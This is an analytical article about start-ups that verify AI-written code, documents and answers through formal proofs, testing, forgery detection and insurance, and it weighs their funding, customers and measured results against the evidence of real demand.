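A growing number of start-ups sell mostly automated checks. Some use AI to prove that code obeys a rule, while others look for faults in documents, images or code without offering proof. A few insurers promise to pay if an AI system performs badly.

### Companies that sell proofs

Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* names four AI companies that offer formal verification: Harmonic, Theorem, Axiom Math and &Truth. Harmonic, co-founded by Robinhood chief executive Vlad Tenev, started with mathematical proofs and expanded into verifying software and chip designs in October 2026, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. Axiom Math also started with mathematics and raised $64 million in 2025. Theorem, which worked with Anthropic on the 123 libraries,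 raised $6 million to build tools that check AI-written software, VentureBeat reported.

&Truth is the newest of the four companies. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) describes tools, still in development, that should check code in many programming languages and produce proofs that outsiders can inspect. The company's co-chief executive, Clark Barrett, helped create a reasoning program that he says Amazon uses billions of times a day. Ullrich (2026), who helps run the organisation that develops Lean, announced that he was joining &Truth as "Chief Lean Officer".

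&Truth estimates that AI makes formal verification at least 100 times faster and that its own software adds another factor of 100. Together these would reduce the 20 person-years spent verifying seL4, or about 36,000 hours, to less than four hours. The company published no benchmarks with the claim. Even if the estimate is right for proofs, people would still need time to agree on what to prove.

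### How Sequent proves a rule about withdrawals

Sequent, a London start-up, raised $2.2 million in November 2026 and will begin with blockchain contracts, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026). These contracts are programs that hold and move digital money without anyone approving each payment.

Dina (2026) recounts in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* how the company grew out of a mistake by Charles Cooper, now its chief executive. In 2021 Cooper accidentally introduced a flaw into the compiler for Vyper, a language for writing smart contracts. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a machine can run. This one sometimes left out a lock that should have stopped a user from starting a second operation halfway through the first. In 2023 attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million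 from the exchange Curve and other projects. A reviewer could not have found the error by reading the contracts' original code, because it appeared only in the compiler's translation.

Sequent sells a product called Alan. The customer's engineers write a safety rule in ordinary language, such as "no user can withdraw more than their balance". AI then searches for a proof, and HOL4, a separate checker that contains no AI, accepts or rejects it. Curve is the first paying customer. For one type of Curve's pools (shared funds that people deposit money into), Alan has proved that no user can take more than a set limit from the depositors, whatever the user does and in whatever order. Curve can ask for a new proof each time it changes the code.

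Curve's engineers need to know what the rule means, but not how to write a proof. Suppose a user with €100 asks for €80 twice at the same moment. If the formal version of the rule compares each request with the balance when the user made it, it allows both requests and the user gets €160. The English sentence doesn't specify which balance counts. Someone has to notice the ambiguity, and that takes knowledge of how people steal from such contracts. Curve's managers also have to decide whether the proved limit is low enough, a business decision they can probably make without help.

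### How Harmonic checks a program

Harmonic illustrates its product with Heartbleed, a famous flaw in software that secures internet connections. One computer could send another a short message, state its length and request it back. If the first computer sent "cat" but gave its length as 500 characters, the second returned "cat" followed by 497 characters from its own memory, which might include passwords.

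Harmonic's *Aristotle* sets out the steps of a job:

1. A compiler without AI translates the customer's code into Lean.
2. The customer describes a property in plain English, here "The response is never longer than the request", and AI turns it into a theorem. Engineers can also write the property into the code themselves.
3. AI searches for a proof, and Lean checks every step.
4. The customer learns that the property is proved, refuted or unresolved.

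A refuted property comes with an input that makes the program fail. Anyone who can run the program can confirm the fault, as Pentium owners could confirm theirs with a spreadsheet. A proved property takes more knowledge to interpret, because the customer has to read the list of assumptions and consider whether the property was the right one. For example, a program that answered "cat" with three letters of somebody's password would satisfy the Heartbleed property. If a property is unresolved, the customer still doesn't know whether it holds, but does know which part needs a specialist.

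Harmonic also offers to find the properties a program should have. This would help customers who don't know what to ask for, but they are also the least able to tell whether the list of properties is complete.

The people who praise the tool on Harmonic's site are specialists in their own subjects. A verification engineer at the chip company Tensordyne says it saved the team from writing properties by hand and gives designers instant feedback. Harmonic says the tool found bugs 110,000 clock ticks deep in Tensordyne's hardest circuit. These engineers needed less knowledge of formal methods than before, but they already understood chips.

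### Proving an answer to a tax question

Pramaana Labs applies the same approach to advice. According to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026), its product checks an AI system's answers against the rules of a field and withholds any answer it can't prove correct. The company is starting with tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance.

Tax is the most promising of these because legislators have already written the rules. Suppose a freelancer asks whether she can deduct a €2,000 laptop. The software could prove that the rules allow it if she uses the laptop only for work. But she has to tell the software how she uses it, and if what she says is false, the proof doesn't show that she can take the deduction. Somebody who knows tax law also has to put the rules into formal language and update them every year. Diagnosis looks much harder,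 since no rulebook determines which disease a patient has.

The usefulness of such a product also depends on how often it gives an answer. If it answers 30 questions out of 100, an accountant still has to deal with the other 70, which are likely to be the difficult ones.

### Checks that don't prove anything

Most commercial checking of AI output involves no proof. Companies that make coding agents typically use "verification" to mean that the agent runs tests or criticises its own work, or that another model judges it. Barrett told Latent Space that such methods find a lot of problems, but that their users never know whether any remain.

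Investors have still backed these methods. Synthesized, which automates software testing, raised $20 million in 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *Startup using AI to automate software testing*). Qodo, which checks code for errors and security problems, raised $70 million (Delimiter, *Qodo Secures $70M for AI Code Verification Platform*).

Veridox, a company in Manchester, looks for faked documents and images in insurance claims. An insurer's clerk can't tell whether a photograph of a dented car is genuine, and even a specialist may struggle. The software scans each file for signs of editing and passes suspicious ones to human investigators, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Veridox raises $6.5M to detect AI-faked images in insurance claims*. The company also plans an "AI Courtroom", in which one AI agent argues that an image is real, another that it is fake, and a third decides. Carro and colleagues tested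 similar debates, which gave most AI judges little help. Debate might work better here if the agents find evidence in the image that the judge would otherwise miss.

Veridox says its customers include the Canadian insurer Wawanesa and two law firms. Stanciuc reports no error rates, which an insurer would need before relying on the tool. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims contain fakes. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of genuine claims would send investigators 180 claims with fakes and 490 genuine ones. A detector with the same catch rate that wrongly flags only 0.5% would send them 49 genuine claims, yet both could truthfully advertise that they catch 90% of fakes.

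### Insurance for AI mistakes

A buyer can also leave the checking to an insurer. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from underperforming AI. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raised $15 million to combine insurance with a safety standard and audits.

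Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy is 95% when an insurance policy starts and later falls to 85%, a drop that could trigger a payment. The chatbot would then give 150 wrong answers in every 1,000, up from the 50 expected at the start. Such a policy protects a firm against an AI system getting worse, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and it may pay nothing for the expected errors.

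As with other guarantees, the buyer needs little specialist knowledge, but the insurer needs people or tools that can check a sample of the chatbot's answers to measure whether it was right 95% of the time. This arrangement has a clear advantage over the audits in Gujarat, where auditors kept clients by reporting flattering measurements, because an insurer that accepts such a measurement will lose money on the policy.

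Insurers face a further risk because many of their customers may use the same model. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a year. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay about €10 million and will almost never pay more than €20 million. If all the firms rely on one model that fails for everyone at once, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing €1 billion. Probably for this reason, some large insurers instead asked American regulators in late 2025 to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers have published little about how many AI policies they have sold or what they have paid out, so it is hard to say how many buyers want this protection.

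### Investment, customers and measured results

Four of these companies show how far apart the different kinds of evidence can be.

| Company | Money raised | Customers or users it names | Measured effect on errors or checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| &Truth | $70 million | None at its launch | Speed estimates without benchmarks |
| Harmonic | About $295 million by late 2025 | Tensordyne, the DIII-D fusion laboratory | Results from single projects |
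| Sequent | $2.2 million | Curve, which pays | No figures given |
| Veridox | $7.8 million | Wawanesa, Kennedys, DAC Beachcroft | No figures given |

The funding shows what investors hope for, since a venture fund can sensibly back a company that will probably fail if success would pay enough. Some of these investors may also care about more than profit. Jaan Tallinn, whose firm co-led Sequent's round, has long funded work on AI safety, and &Truth says its backers included leaders in AI safety, though it did not name them.

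Paying customers are better evidence of demand, but the companies that sell proofs have few public examples. Sequent has the clearest one, though it has the least money of the companies in the table. Customers can also have mixed reasons for buying. Deutsche Bank uses Synthesized's product but had already invested in the company, so its custom is weaker evidence of demand than that of a customer with no stake in it.

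Measured results are the scarcest of all. The closest example comes from DIII-D in San Diego, where staff gave Harmonic's tool one research paper and a 254-word prompt. In four hours it reproduced an algorithm from the laboratory's control system and verified that the C code was safe, according to the laboratory's Mitchell Clark. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* traces the exercise to an abstract by General Atomics. Nobody gave a second team the same task without the tool, so the exercise doesn't show how much time the tool saved. The laboratory also already had a working version of the algorithm. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes another project, in which Harmonic's tool fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version gave the same results. The company says the new version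 is 31% to 38% faster. That is a measured benefit to the customer, but in the program's speed rather than the time people spend checking it.

A convincing trial would be fairly easy to run. A company could plant faults in 50 programs, have ordinary engineers check half of them with the tool and half without it, and count the faults missed and the hours spent. It would also have to count the hours spent writing the properties that the tool checks.

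### Is there a market?

The companies argue that proofs are getting easier to produce while the amount of code to check is growing. Attackers also have AI now. Anthropic's researchers warn that AI can easily find and exploit bugs, and Cooper argues that banks and governments can no longer protect old code by keeping it private. Some buyers seem to be reconsidering formal methods. Jane Street's *Formal methods and the future of programming* (June 2026) says that its author told people for 25 years that the trading firm was not interested in them, before taking another look. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports that security audits are using the methods more as AI improves, although the company sells such audits.

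Even if demand grows, the start-ups may not get the money. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a general-purpose model formalise one of Anthropic's software kits. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. Andrews and Zhang used the same model, Opus 5.5, for their work on Python without involving a verification company. Google DeepMind published its proofs about Signal for anyone to use. Blockchain developers are also doing similar work for themselves. Input Output's *End-to-end automated formal verification arrives for Cardano smart contracts* announces tools for contracts on its own network, and StarkWare's *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026) releases proofs about the company's product.

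This seems a serious threat to any company whose main product is the proof itself. Lean is free, and a proof is equally good whoever wrote it. A specialist company could still charge for the parts that Lean doesn't check. Harmonic's compiler is one example, since a customer who asks a general model to translate C into Lean must check whether the translation is faithful. Help with specifications is another, but it looks more like consulting than software, and it would need the specialists that customers hoped to do without.

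Customers may also want the "verified" label more than the checking itself. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, examined libcrux, a library that its makers present as formally verified. It reported two bugs in the mathematical specification of an encryption method and one in a proof that the documentation called complete. The consultancy was in a public dispute with the makers, so its account is hardly neutral, but a proof that code meets its specification can't reveal bugs in the specification. Mathematics has a similar problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that readers should run certain tests before they trust AI-written Lean code, and that in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically. If mathematicians had not finished checking what those proofs established,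 a purchasing manager is unlikely to work out what a vendor's label covers.

The early buyers are also unusual in that they bear a large part of the loss from a mistake themselves and find out about it fairly soon. Curve's depositors can lose their money within minutes and take it elsewhere if they are worried. A chip company loses a lot of money if a fault reaches the factory. Insurers lose money on every fake claim they accept, and Aviva alone uncovered more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, or about £12,700 each.

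Even in blockchain, proofs about code may address only a small part of the losses. *Smart Contract Formal Verification*, by the security firm Hacken, reports that $764 million was lost in 67 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, 88% of it through operational failures, which presumably include stolen keys. That leaves about $92 million for everything else, including faulty code. One quarter may not be typical, and code may cause fewer losses partly because projects already check it. But a project with €100,000 to spend on security might reasonably spend most of it protecting its keys.

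Companies will find it harder to sell automated verification to buyers who don't bear the losses from errors. For example, a town council whose software underpays housing benefit by €10 a month saves money as long as nobody checks the software.
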